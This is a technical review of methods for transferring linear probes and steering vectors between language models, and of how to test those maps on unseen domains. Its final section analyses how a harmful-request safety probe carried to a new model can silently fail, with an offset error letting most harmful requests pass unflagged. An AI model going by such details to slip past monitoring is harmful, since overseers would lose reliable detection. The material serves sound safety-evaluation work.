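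The carried vector and the receiving model's own vector were compared by steering with each and measuring how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. The two sets of changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 about halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers. With a ridge map, which can also stretch the space, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78.

Murphy and Brostow say the rotation recovers 92% of the steering achieved by the best linear map, the ridge map. That figure isn't a share of the native effect. The steering score is also a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effect, so a vector that changed every word half as much as the native one would still score 1.

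They do measure the size of the effect in their experiments with image models. They carried vectors for held-out objects from language models into three kinds of receiver. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, the carried vectors made the model name the intended object instead in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for its own vectors. In the image generator SDXL, the rates were 55% for carried vectors and 89% for its own. In image classifiers trained without any text, the carried vectors raised the intended class's score only 23% as much as the classifiers' own vectors did.

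A rotation can therefore transfer much of a steering vector's effect, even though Armstrong and colleagues' rotations had negative R² within a single domain. Murphy and Brostow found that rescaling each model's space by its own covariance before and after rotating brought the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as the ridge map's. So the rotation alone seems to do worse mostly because it can't scale different axes by different amounts.

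#### Fitting on output vectors alone

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted their map on the models' output word vectors and used it to transfer steering vectors between models. These word vectors are part of the models' weights, so fitting the map requires no text. The map therefore has no fitting domain in the usual sense, and every text on which the steering vector is used is new to it.

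The drawback is that output vectors behave like probes, because the model uses them to score activations. Suppose the two models' activations satisfy h_B = M h_A, with M invertible, and both models give every word the same score. Then

u_A·h_A = u_B·h_B = (Mᵀ u_B)·h_A

so u_B = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ u_A. A map fitted on output vectors therefore estimates (Mᵀ)⁻¹, whereas a steering vector needs M. As with the transfer rules for probes and steering vectors, the two agree only if M is a rotation or reflection.

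Output vectors also belong to the final layer, but people usually steer earlier layers. Murphy and Brostow tested the effect of using output vectors without tracing them back through the layers. A linear map fitted on them reached a correlation of 0.68 halfway through the models and in late layers. At 20 to 33% of the depth, it reached only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for vectors traced back to the right layer. A map that needs no text may therefore work reasonably well late in a model but poorly near the start.

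### Why new concepts are easier than new kinds of text

These positive results are compatible with the collapse on arithmetic because the tests asked less of the maps in two ways.

The first is that a new concept often changes the activations less than a new kind of text does. Two sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour share a template, much of their vocabulary and probably most of the directions in which their activations vary. A map fitted on one set can learn how the models represent agreement, reluctance or concern for the user, and this can carry over to the other set. Arithmetic problems and trivia questions differ in template, vocabulary and the directions in which their activations vary, and probably in their average activation too.

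The second is that moving a steering vector requires the map to get only one direction right, while R² also counts errors in every other direction and in the offset. Kim and Han's map from a single source model to Mistral can produce vectors in at most 299 of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, so it must miss any variation outside that space. On average, a random direction would have about 7% of its squared length inside the space. Yet refusal vectors built there kept 71 to 98% of the native effect, so the part of refusal that matters for steering must lie largely along directions in which the anchors vary.

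That depends on the fitting texts, so a map won't always carry even a single direction well. When Armstrong and colleagues carried a direction for correct answers through a map fitted only on arithmetic questions, the direction produced 15% of the native improvement on trivia. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on varied Wikipedia text, kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect for truthfulness and sentiment, even though both concepts were new, as was the prompt format for truthfulness. Varied fitting texts are more likely to include differences related to a new concept, even if nobody chose the texts for that concept.

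## Held-out languages and prompt formats

A mostly English collection of web pages contains little text in other languages and almost none of the markup that surrounds a chat prompt. Chen and colleagues tested maps on both in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (NeurIPS 2025). A vector for replying in German transferred almost completely between two models, while one for Czech hardly transferred at all. Transfer on chat prompts was weak.

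### Two maps trained together

Chen and colleagues paired Pythia 70M with 160M, GPT-2 small with medium, and Gemma-2 2B with 9B. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a mostly English collection of web pages, using up to 512 tokens of each sample (128 for Gemma). They used every token except special ones, such as the marker for the start of a text.

For each pair they trained a map U from the smaller model to the larger and a map D in the other direction, by minimising

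‖U(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖D(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖D(U(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖U(D(h_B)) − h_B‖²

where h_A and h_B are the smaller and larger models' activations at the same token, and each term is an average over coordinates. The first two terms penalise wrong predictions and the last two penalise inexact round trips. Chen and colleagues set α to 1. The round-trip terms use the same web text as the others, so they add no information about directions in which that text doesn't vary.

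To test a map, the researchers ran one model up to the chosen layer, passed its activations through the map, and let the other model finish the computation. They measured the next-token loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Mapping from Gemma 9B to 2B gave a loss of 2.73, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone. Mapping from 2B to 9B raised the loss much more, from 2.36 for the 9B model alone to 3.28, which is also worse than the 2B model alone.

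### Which features and probes transfer badly

When Chen and colleagues transferred sparse autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one without further training, the autoencoders left 39 to 52% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, compared with 11 to 21% in the smaller model's. This is partly because the transferred features can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

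To see which features transferred worst, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but replacing the content words with unrelated ones. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic if it was active on only some. They then compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions before and after transfer. Structural features mostly transferred well, but semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They point out that structural features are active more often, so fitting favors preserving them. The categories are rough, though. For example, a feature for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewriting keeps that word.

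The probe tests used eight classification datasets from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Each probe used between 1 and 50 features of an autoencoder transferred from Pythia 70M to 160M. Without retraining, the probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code and language. The same two kinds of data also caused problems in GPT-2.

Retraining the probes on the same features in the larger model brought their accuracy close to the native level, even for code and language. So the features still separated the classes, but the old probes combined them with the wrong weights or threshold. A wrong offset could cause this, since code and foreign-language text probably have different average activations from English web pages. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

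They also transferred an ordinary linear probe, which reads the activation directly. Its average accuracy was similar to that of a native probe.

### Steering into 20 languages

The steering experiment used EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with translations. For each of 20 languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens in that language, and scaled the difference to length 1. They steered with the resulting vector v by changing each activation to

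h′ = h + (z̄ − v·h) v

This sets the component along v to z̄, its average on text in the chosen language. In the transfer, only the direction v came from the source model. The strength, z̄, was recalculated in the target model.

The steered models answered 163 prompts that did not request a language, and a language detector counted the replies in the intended one. This count doesn't measure whether the replies made sense. Without steering, at most 1% of replies were in the intended language. The table shows this percentage for native and transferred vectors.

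| Language | 2B, native | 2B, transferred from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, transferred from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Dutch | 67 | 64 | 9 | 53 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 63 | 9 | 62 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
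| Romanian | 40 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Finnish | 40 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Slovene | 28 | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 31 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Estonian | 28 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Slovak | 19 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lithuanian | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Vectors transferred into the 2B model kept 54% of the native success rate on average, but few languages were close to that average. Six kept more than 80% and eight kept less than 10%.

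Only German had a clearly higher success rate when transferring into the 9B model than in the other direction, and the difference was just four points. Average success into the 9B model was still a higher share of the native rate, at 71%, because the native vectors failed for nine languages in that model, which lowered the native average.

Chen and colleagues summarise each result as the transferred success rate divided by the native one, limited to between 0 and 1. They report that these ratios cluster near 0 and 1. In the 9B model, however, the native vector worked in less than 10% of replies for every language with a ratio of 1. Romanian counts as complete transfer because the transferred vector produced one Romanian reply out of 163 and the native vector produced none. Polish also scores 1 because each vector produced one Polish reply.

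The native French vector's failure in the 9B model is odd, because the same vector produced French in 77% of replies after being mapped into the 2B model. It evidently contains a usable direction for French, so the problem must be something else about the vector or the strength at which the researchers applied it.

The clearest evidence comes from languages whose native vectors work in both models. German and Spanish vectors transfer well both ways. The map fails for Czech, Slovene, Bulgarian, Estonian and Slovak, whose native vectors have rates of 19 to 55% but whose transferred vectors never exceed 2%.

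### Whether the fitting text explains the gaps

Chen and colleagues estimated how common each language is by running a language detector on the sentences of 100,000 OpenWebText samples. More common languages tended to transfer better.

One would expect this if the fitting text left out the directions that matter. The Gemma maps were fitted on at most 23 million tokens of text. A language that made up one token in 10,000 would contribute about 2,300 activations, roughly one for each dimension of the 2B model's activations, and many of them would come from neighbouring words in the same few texts.

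But Chen and colleagues did not vary the share of each language in the fitting text, so the correlation could have other causes. Languages that are rare in OpenWebText are probably also rare in Gemma's training data, and the two models may have learned to represent them less similarly. In that case, no map could transfer Czech as well as German, even if it were fitted on much more Czech.

Similarity to English might matter too. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared models each trained on a single language and found that the more two languages differed in grammar, the less alike the models' activations were on translated sentences (a rank correlation of −0.64). The models were trained on similar amounts of text, so how common the languages are can't easily explain this. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, though, the two factors overlap, because many of the common languages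 are also close relatives of English.

Frequency alone can't explain the Greek results. Greek makes up the same share of the fitting text in both directions, and its native vectors work about equally well in both models, but the transferred vector succeeded in 48% of replies in the 2B model and 4% in the 9B model. The poor quality of the upward map may explain some of this difference.

A direct test would be to add Czech text to the fitting data, or remove the German text, and keep everything else the same. This need not take much computation. For the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues estimate that fitting the maps takes about 1% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder on the larger model.

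### Other tests across languages

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* successfully maps activations between languages. Each language has its own model, so each pair of languages needs its own map, fitted on translated sentences. The experiment can show that an English model and a German model organise their activations in similar ways, but it doesn't test whether a map between two multilingual models, fitted on English, still works on German.

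There seems to be no published test of whether a map can transfer other concepts, such as truthfulness, to a language missing from its fitting data. This may be easier than transferring a vector for the language itself. English text hardly varies in language, but it can vary widely in sentiment or subject, and a multilingual model may represent these similarly in every language. *LangBridge* (2024) provides some indirect evidence for this. Its method improves reasoning in low-resource languages using only English training data, which the paper attributes to the language-neutral representations of multilingual models. But the paper doesn't test whether a probe or steering vector transfers.

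### Chat prompts

A chat model receives each message inside a template. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the template's special tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Ordinary web pages don't contain these tokens.

Chen and colleagues ran what seems to be the only direct test of a map fitted on raw text and used on chat-formatted prompts. They fitted maps between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and transferred steering vectors for following instructions about the form of a reply. Vectors for instructions about upper and lower case were the easiest to transfer from the larger model to the smaller. Some transferred vectors worked as well as the native ones, but none worked better. Transfer from the smaller model to the larger was generally weak, even where native steering worked well.

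The researchers suspect that the prompt template caused the failure. They computed each vector at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed template tokens that were absent from the data used to fit the map. If they are right, the problem is probably in the map's matrix, because taking a mean difference cancels both the map's offset and the template's constant contribution. The mean difference depends on how activations at those tokens vary with the instruction, and the map was fitted without examples of that variation.

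The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chat template. Some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy before transfer, and following an instruction is a different task from replying in another language. Refitting the map on chat-formatted text would separate the template's effect from these other factors, but Chen and colleagues leave that for future work.

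Results from other groups don't fill the gap. Sadeghi and Becker used instruction-tuned models but fitted and tested the maps on raw prompts without a chat template. Their transferred probes might work as well on chat prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

There also seems to be no published test of a map fitted on raw text between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then used on chat prompts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a map to do worse on chat prompts. It found that the two versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations at matching depths on web text, but that the similarity is much lower in the later layers on prompts designed to test instruction following. The paper measured similarity without fitting a map, so a linear map might still link the two versions on the instruction-following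 prompts. But a map fitted on web text could score very well on web text without being fitted to the differences that instruction tuning introduced.

### Token position

Many researchers fit maps only at the last token of each text. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) fits a nonlinear map this way, using about 1,000 instruction conversations. But people may want to use a map to score or steer a model at every token, including those in the middle of a sentence.

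No one seems to have directly tested a map fitted at the last token and then used at every token. Sadeghi and Becker found that a probe's score at the last token separated the classes better than its highest score over all tokens, but they compared these scores within single models, so they didn't test maps between models.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* contains the closest test. The researchers fitted maps on activations averaged over whole sentences, with more weight on later tokens, then applied them at a single word in the middle of a prompt. They ran an English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", mapped its activation at "France" into a German model, and used the result to replace the activation at the country's name in a prompt about a different country. They did this at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last, and counted it as a success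 if the capital of France became more likely as the answer.

Activations mapped with a rotation succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases across five target languages, compared with 76 to 98% for activations from the target model itself and about 50% for random activations with realistic averages and variation. The rotation also beat random activations on six other kinds of fact between English and German, such as the city a landmark is in, though some of these sets were small.

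These rates are less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the replacement flips the model's prediction, but an answer can become more likely without becoming the model's first choice. The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language to favour the rotation. For German, the rate was 85% with the chosen layer and 80% with a fixed one.

A ridge map with an offset did worse than the rotation on this test, although it had predicted sentence averages more accurately (a mean squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.69, at the final layer). At the country's name, it produced activations that were too large, which raised the probability of both capitals and often raised that of the original capital more. The researchers attribute this to a uniform shift in the model's output that has little to do with the inserted country. An offset suited to sentence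 averages could cause such a shift at a single word, and so could a matrix that stretches directions in which single words vary more than averages do. The rotation had no offset and could not stretch anything, which made it less accurate on sentence averages but may have helped it when the position changed.

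## How to test a map on data it was not fitted on

A random split of one dataset can't reveal a wrong offset or missing directions. A better test uses a kind of text that is absent from the fitting data and helps explain any failure. Sadeghi and Becker come closest to such a test, but they fitted their maps on only one kind of text.

### Choosing what to hold out

The experimenter should label every text by subject, task, language and prompt format, and put each group entirely in either the fitting data or the test data. If arithmetic is the held-out domain, the fitting data should contain no arithmetic problems or accounting exercises that require the same calculations. Such overlap is easy to miss, which is why Murphy and Brostow kept words with a common stem on the same side of the split.

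Format needs its own test because it often changes together with the subject. Suppose someone fits a map on trivia questions without a chat template and finds that it fails on arithmetic problems with one. Testing the map on arithmetic without the template and on trivia with it would separate the effects of subject and format. Translating the trivia questions into Czech would change the language while keeping the subject the same.

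An experimenter with data from several domains can leave out one at a time. Nine domains give nine maps, each fitted on eight domains and tested on the ninth. This design is common in research on domain generalisation, which studies how well models perform on kinds of data absent from their training. It prevents a conclusion from depending on a single test domain that happens to be unusually easy or hard. It also resembles how people would use a map, since they would probably fit it on all the data they had and then apply it to new kinds of data. But the results still depend on which domains are included. If all nine are sets of English questions, nine good scores are little evidence that a map would work on code or chat logs.

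The fitting data should also exclude the texts used to define the concept, even if their labels are left out. Otherwise the map may reproduce the native steering vector, as it did in the first experiment by Huang and colleagues. It is safest to use four separate sets of texts: one for fitting the map, one for building the probe or steering vector, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.

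### Choosing settings without the test domain

The experimenter also has to choose a layer, a ridge penalty λ and, if the map is used for steering, a steering strength. Choosing the values that work best on the test domain makes the map look better than it would be in use. Armstrong and colleagues did this when they reported each pair's best correction rate over 128 settings.

A choice made on one set of questions can fail on another, even within a single model. Sadeghi and Becker picked the direction that steered truthfulness best on one set of held-out questions, then tried it on a second set. In two of Gemma's later layers, it pushed the answers slightly the wrong way, while the ordinary mean difference still pushed them the right way. Steering had little effect at those layers, so the chosen direction had probably scored best on the first set by luck.

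Choosing settings on unseen texts from the fitting domains is safer, but it works poorly for λ because those texts vary so little in the directions that matter in other domains. Repeating the leave-one-out procedure within the fitting data is better. If arithmetic is the test domain and eight others remain, the experimenter fits a map for each candidate λ on seven of the eight, scores the maps on the remaining one, and repeats this until each of the eight has been left out once. The experimenter then uses the λ with the best average score to fit a map on all eight domains, and tests only that map on arithmetic.

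Doing this for each of nine test domains takes 36 preliminary fits per value of λ, one for each pair of domains left out. The fits take little compute because ridge regression has a closed-form solution. The same procedure can choose the layer and the steering strength. Murphy and Brostow similarly chose the steering strength for a model that answers questions about images by using pairs of objects that did not appear in the test.

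It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as success. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 80% and 50%, which left nine of their twelve cases inconclusive. If they had looked at the data first, they could easily have chosen thresholds that gave a neater result.

### Ceilings and floors

A score such as 70% accuracy means little without knowing what a perfect map and a useless one would have scored. Five comparisons help.

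| Comparison | How to make it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Native probe or steering vector | Build it in the target model from the same labelled texts | Blaming the map when the concept is hard to detect or steer in the target model |
| Shuffled pairs | Refit the map after pairing each source activation with the target activation for another text in the same domain | Crediting the map with matching texts when it only gets the averages right |
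| Permuted labels | Shuffle the concept's labels, rebuild the source vector or probe, and transfer it | Mistaking a resemblance that any direction would have for a shared concept |
| Random direction | Steer with a random vector at the same side effect | Crediting the vector with changes that any disturbance would cause |
| In-domain map of the same size | Fit a map on the same number of texts from the test domain | Blaming the change of domain when the map had too few texts |

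Comparing a transferred tool with a native one is informative only if the native one works. Sadeghi and Becker reported the ratio for a probe only if the native probe had an AUROC of at least 0.6, and for a steering vector only if the native effect was clearly different from zero. Gemma's native mean difference for sentiment barely passed the AUROC threshold, at 0.63. Mean differences transferred into Gemma and used as probes then had ratios above 2, because the ratio divides by the native AUROC's margin over chance, which was only 0.13.

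Permuting the labels shows how similar two vectors can be by chance. In ten of Sadeghi and Becker's twelve cases, the transferred mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.81 with the native one. With permuted labels, the top 5% of similarities began anywhere from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the case, even though the vectors have thousands of coordinates. Chance similarities can probably be this high because activations vary mostly along a few directions, so even meaningless differences between groups of texts tend to lie along them. A similarity of 0.6 could therefore be strong evidence for one pair of models and none for another.

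Comparison with a random direction matters most when the measure is how many wrong answers become right. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further attempts. They steered each model with its own vector for "unknown", which should make it decline to answer, yet 11% of these answers became correct in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma. A random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences between these rates mean little, but steering in a random direction clearly can correct some answers. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare their correction rates with those from a random direction.

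The random vector had much less effect on the rate of declining to answer, which the "unknown" vector was meant to change. On questions where the model kept changing its wrong answer, the native vector raised that rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for the random vector.

Armstrong and colleagues included an in-domain map fitted on the same number of texts, so a shortage of texts alone can't explain why the trivia map did so much worse on arithmetic. The experimenter should also test the shuffled map on the held-out domain, which Armstrong and colleagues did not do.

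### Why a working stitch is weak evidence

Some researchers judge a map by using it to stitch two networks together, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, and checking the combined network's answers. Several later papers found that a stitched network can give the right answers even if its two halves rely on different information.

In one experiment in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained a linear stitching layer between the networks so that each colour produced a particular digit as the answer. The stitched network gave the assigned digit 100% of the time, compared with 99% accuracy for the digit network on real digits, although its inputs contained no digits.

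Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random vectors grouped into clusters, one for each class. They stitched these into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was again 100%, compared with 76% for the original network on photographs. They argue that a linear layer can succeed whenever the classes form separate clusters, because it only has to send each cluster to a place where the second network gives the desired answer. When they spread the clusters out until they overlapped, accuracy fell.

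In these experiments, the stitching layer could produce any activations that led to the right answer. A ridge map has a harder task because it has to reproduce the target model's own activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared matching activations with training on the answers by checking whether each method rated each layer of an image classifier as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. Matching activations passed this check for every layer, while training on the answers passed it for 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in another.

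Balogh and Jelasity explain that training a map on the answers tends to create activations that lead the second network to the right answer but are unlike those it normally computes. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had suspected something similar in *Model Stitching*, after they stitched together layers that were far apart and still got high accuracy.

Experimenters should fit cross-model maps using only activations, not the task's answers, for example by ridge regression from one model's activations to the other's. Even then, a transferred probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the lies in a test set are longer than the true statements, a probe that detects length will appear to detect lies. The test should therefore include a held-out domain where true and false statements have similar length and style.

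Fitting a map to match activations can also hide differences between two networks if the fitting inputs don't expose them. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation at the chosen layer is almost the same as for an ordinary photograph. They fit the stitching layer on many images made this way and test it on ordinary ones.

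The stitch still works if the second network also responds to each artificial image as it does to the original. Otherwise, the stitch learns responses that are wrong for ordinary images. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial images were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching results suggested. The method would be harder to use on language models, because an experimenter can't adjust a word as gradually as a pixel.

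A failed stitch is also ambiguous because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it could mean either that no good linear map exists or that training didn't find one. If a map fitted by ridge regression fails, the result is ambiguous in the same way when the fitting texts omit important directions.

### Telling missing data from different geometry

To find the cause of a failure, the experimenter can fit the map on increasing numbers of texts from the same domains, then on a fixed total number of texts from increasing numbers of domains. For each series, they can plot both R² and offset-corrected R² on the held-out domain.

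If offset-corrected R² rises with the number of texts, the map was fitted on too few texts. If it levels off as texts increase but rises with the number of domains, the original domains lacked directions that the added domains contain. If it is high throughout while plain R² is low, the main problem is the offset. To distinguish these cases, the plots need to cover many more texts than an activation has dimensions, which usually means tens of thousands.

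The next comparison adds texts from the test domain to the fitting data. A specialised map is fitted on that domain alone, and a pooled map is fitted on the same texts plus those from every other domain. λ is chosen separately for each map, and both are scored on unseen texts. If the same linear relation holds in every domain, the pooled map should match the specialised one given enough data. If the relation differs between domains, the pooled map cannot fit every domain equally well, and it will keep scoring worse than the specialised map however much data is added.

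The table shows five hypothetical results for a map fitted on trivia and tested on arithmetic. In every row, the trivia map has a plain R² of −3.0 on arithmetic. The columns give each map's offset-corrected R² on unseen arithmetic problems.

| Trivia only | Eight domains without arithmetic | All nine domains | Arithmetic only | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only the offset was wrong |
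| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Trivia left out directions that the other domains supply |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only arithmetic texts supply the missing directions |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No single linear map fits all the domains well |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Even arithmetic texts don't give a good linear map |

The plain R² of −3.0 is compatible with all five readings, and each requires a different response. In the first row, the experimenter only has to correct the offset, which can be estimated by running some unlabelled arithmetic problems through both models and averaging the error. With 100 problems, the remaining squared error is only about 1% higher than it would be with the exact offset.

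In the second row, fitting the map on more varied texts solves most of the problem, even if none of them contain arithmetic. In the third row, the fitting data must include arithmetic. This case is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a map on kinds of text they can't anticipate.

The fourth row is a reason to use separate maps or a nonlinear one only if the gap persists as the number of texts grows. A map with one shared matrix and a separate offset for each domain is worth trying first. If that closes the gap, the domains differ only in their offsets. The fifth row could mean that the models represent arithmetic differently, that the relation is strongly nonlinear, or that there were still too few arithmetic problems. Adding problems and trying a nonlinear map would help distinguish these explanations.

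In Armstrong and colleagues' follow-up, the pooled map did about as well on average as the specialised maps. This is evidence against the fourth reading for most of their nine domains, but the average might not show if the pooled map did much worse in one of them.

### What to measure

R² is useful for diagnosing a map, but it doesn't show whether a particular probe or steering vector will work, so each use needs its own measure.

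A probe that ranks texts should be scored by AUROC, and also by d' if the native probe is close to perfect. These scores should be computed within each domain and then over all the domains together. A probe that scores well within every domain but badly on the combined data probably has a different offset error in each domain.

A probe that raises an alarm also needs a threshold, which the experimenter should set before looking at the held-out domain. For example, one could choose the score that 1% of negative texts from the fitting domains exceed, then apply it unchanged to the held-out domain and count the false alarms and misses. Choosing the threshold on the held-out domain would hide the error that a wrong offset causes. If the probe's users plan to adjust the threshold on new unlabelled texts, the test should include that step.

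Steering vectors should be compared at strengths that have the same side effect on unrelated text, which usually requires interpolating between the strengths tested. At small steering strengths, Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect measure K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated in √K. Suppose a vector has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.0009 and 0.4 at K = 0.0036, and the comparison is at K = 0.0016. The square roots of these K values are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.04. Since 0.04 is a third of the way from 0.03 to 0.06, the estimated effect is about 0.27.

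The result can depend on which side effect is measured and on the text used to measure it, so both are worth varying. Measurements of the steering effect should cover what the model writes as well as the probabilities of possible answers.

The results should include every domain's score, because averages can hide large differences. Armstrong and colleagues' average correction rates were almost the same on trivia and arithmetic, but the rates for individual models differed widely between the two. The highest rate for Phi-3-Mini was 50.0% on trivia and 23.7% on arithmetic, while for Llama-1B it was 16.7% on trivia and 40.5% on arithmetic. The results should also point out the worst domain, since the average can hide a probe's failure on one kind of text. However, the lowest of nine noisy scores will tend to be too low by chance, so the experimenter should test that domain again on new texts.

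### How uncertain the results are

Sadeghi and Becker's test of truthfulness probes had about seven answers per question. They used a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the test data. Answers to the same question share a subject and much of their wording, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated texts would. To allow for this, Sadeghi and Becker resampled whole questions with all their answers.

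The difference can be large. For the average of a score over groups of m answers, correlation within the groups multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. With seven answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so the correct confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the answers as independent. The formula doesn't apply exactly to AUROC, but ignoring the groups can make its interval too narrow in the same way.

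An evaluation should score the native and transferred tools on the same resampled questions, so that an unusually easy sample affects both. Resampling the questions doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of fitting texts, since a different set would have given a different map. Refitting the map on several random samples of fitting texts shows how much the results depend on that choice.

Results from different pairs of models may not be independent if the pairs share a model. If Sadeghi and Becker's 12 cases were independent coin flips, the chance of probes transferring better than steering vectors in 11 or more would be only about 0.3%. But the cases share three models, and they warn against treating them as separate confirmations. A simple check is to remove one model at a time and see whether the conclusion holds. Adding models from other families would be more informative than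 adding concepts for the same three.

The number of held-out domains also limits what a test can show. Testing on another thousand arithmetic problems gives a more precise score for arithmetic, but hardly any more information about how the map will do on legal documents. Nine held-out domains give at most nine observations of how the map does on a new domain, and fewer if several of them are similar.

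## What this means for a safety probe carried to another model

A company that replaces its language model may want to keep its probe for detecting harmful requests. If it uses a reverse map to carry the probe over to the new model, every alarm depends on the map and the threshold as well as the probe.

### From an activation to an alarm

The new model reads a request and holds the activation h_B at the last token. The reverse map turns this into a prediction of what the old model would have held, N h_B + c. The old probe scores the prediction, and the system raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold. If h_A is the activation the old model really produces for that request, and e is the map's error, the score is

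w_A·(N h_B + c) = w_A·h_A + w_A·e

The term w_A·h_A is the score the probe would give in its own model. That score can already be wrong, for instance if the probe mostly reacts to alarming words. The term w_A·e is the part of the map's error that lies along the probe's direction. An unfamiliar kind of request can make both errors worse. The two errors can also cancel for a while, so a probe that scores harmless requests too high looks accurate because the map's error lowers those scores.

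Anyone who can still run the old model can separate the two errors. Running the new requests through it gives the probe's original score, w_A·h_A, and subtracting that from the transferred score gives the error the map adds, w_A·e. Labels are needed only to judge whether the original score is right.

If the old model is still running, it could process every request with the old probe attached, so no map would be needed. This means paying to run a second model. The approach also works better for detecting properties of the text, such as harmfulness, than properties of the new model's own state, such as whether it is lying.

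### How much a good AUROC can hide

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests is then 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the share of harmful requests it flags is Φ(d' − 2.33), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table compares a native probe with a d' of 3 and a transferred probe with a d' of 2.

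| Probe | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Transferred, threshold set correctly | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Transferred, all scores one standard deviation too high | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| Transferred, all scores one standard deviation too low | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |

The transferred probe keeps 87% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC but catches only half as many harmful requests. A loss of this size is realistic, since Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of the native d'.

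An offset error leaves the AUROC at 0.92 but changes the other two columns substantially. If the error raises the scores, 100,000 harmless requests set off about 9,200 alarms instead of 1,000, and somebody will notice. If it lowers them, the probe misses 91% of the harmful requests and the alarms nearly stop, which is easy to mistake for good news.

The drop in d' from 3 to 2 could come from either source of error. If the old probe reaches a d' of only 2.5 on these requests in its own model, random map error with a variance equal to 56% of the scores' variance within each class would multiply the scores' spread by 1.25 and reduce d' to 2. It would also raise the false-alarm rate at the old threshold from 1% to about 3%, even with a perfect offset, because more harmless requests would score above the threshold.

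### Probes that fail in their own model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process or a person. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a different collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

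The threshold did worse than the ranking. Set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. These failures occurred in the base models, before any transfer. When Tsatsos applied the probes to later versions of the models, the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, so changing the prompts hurt performance far more than changing the model.

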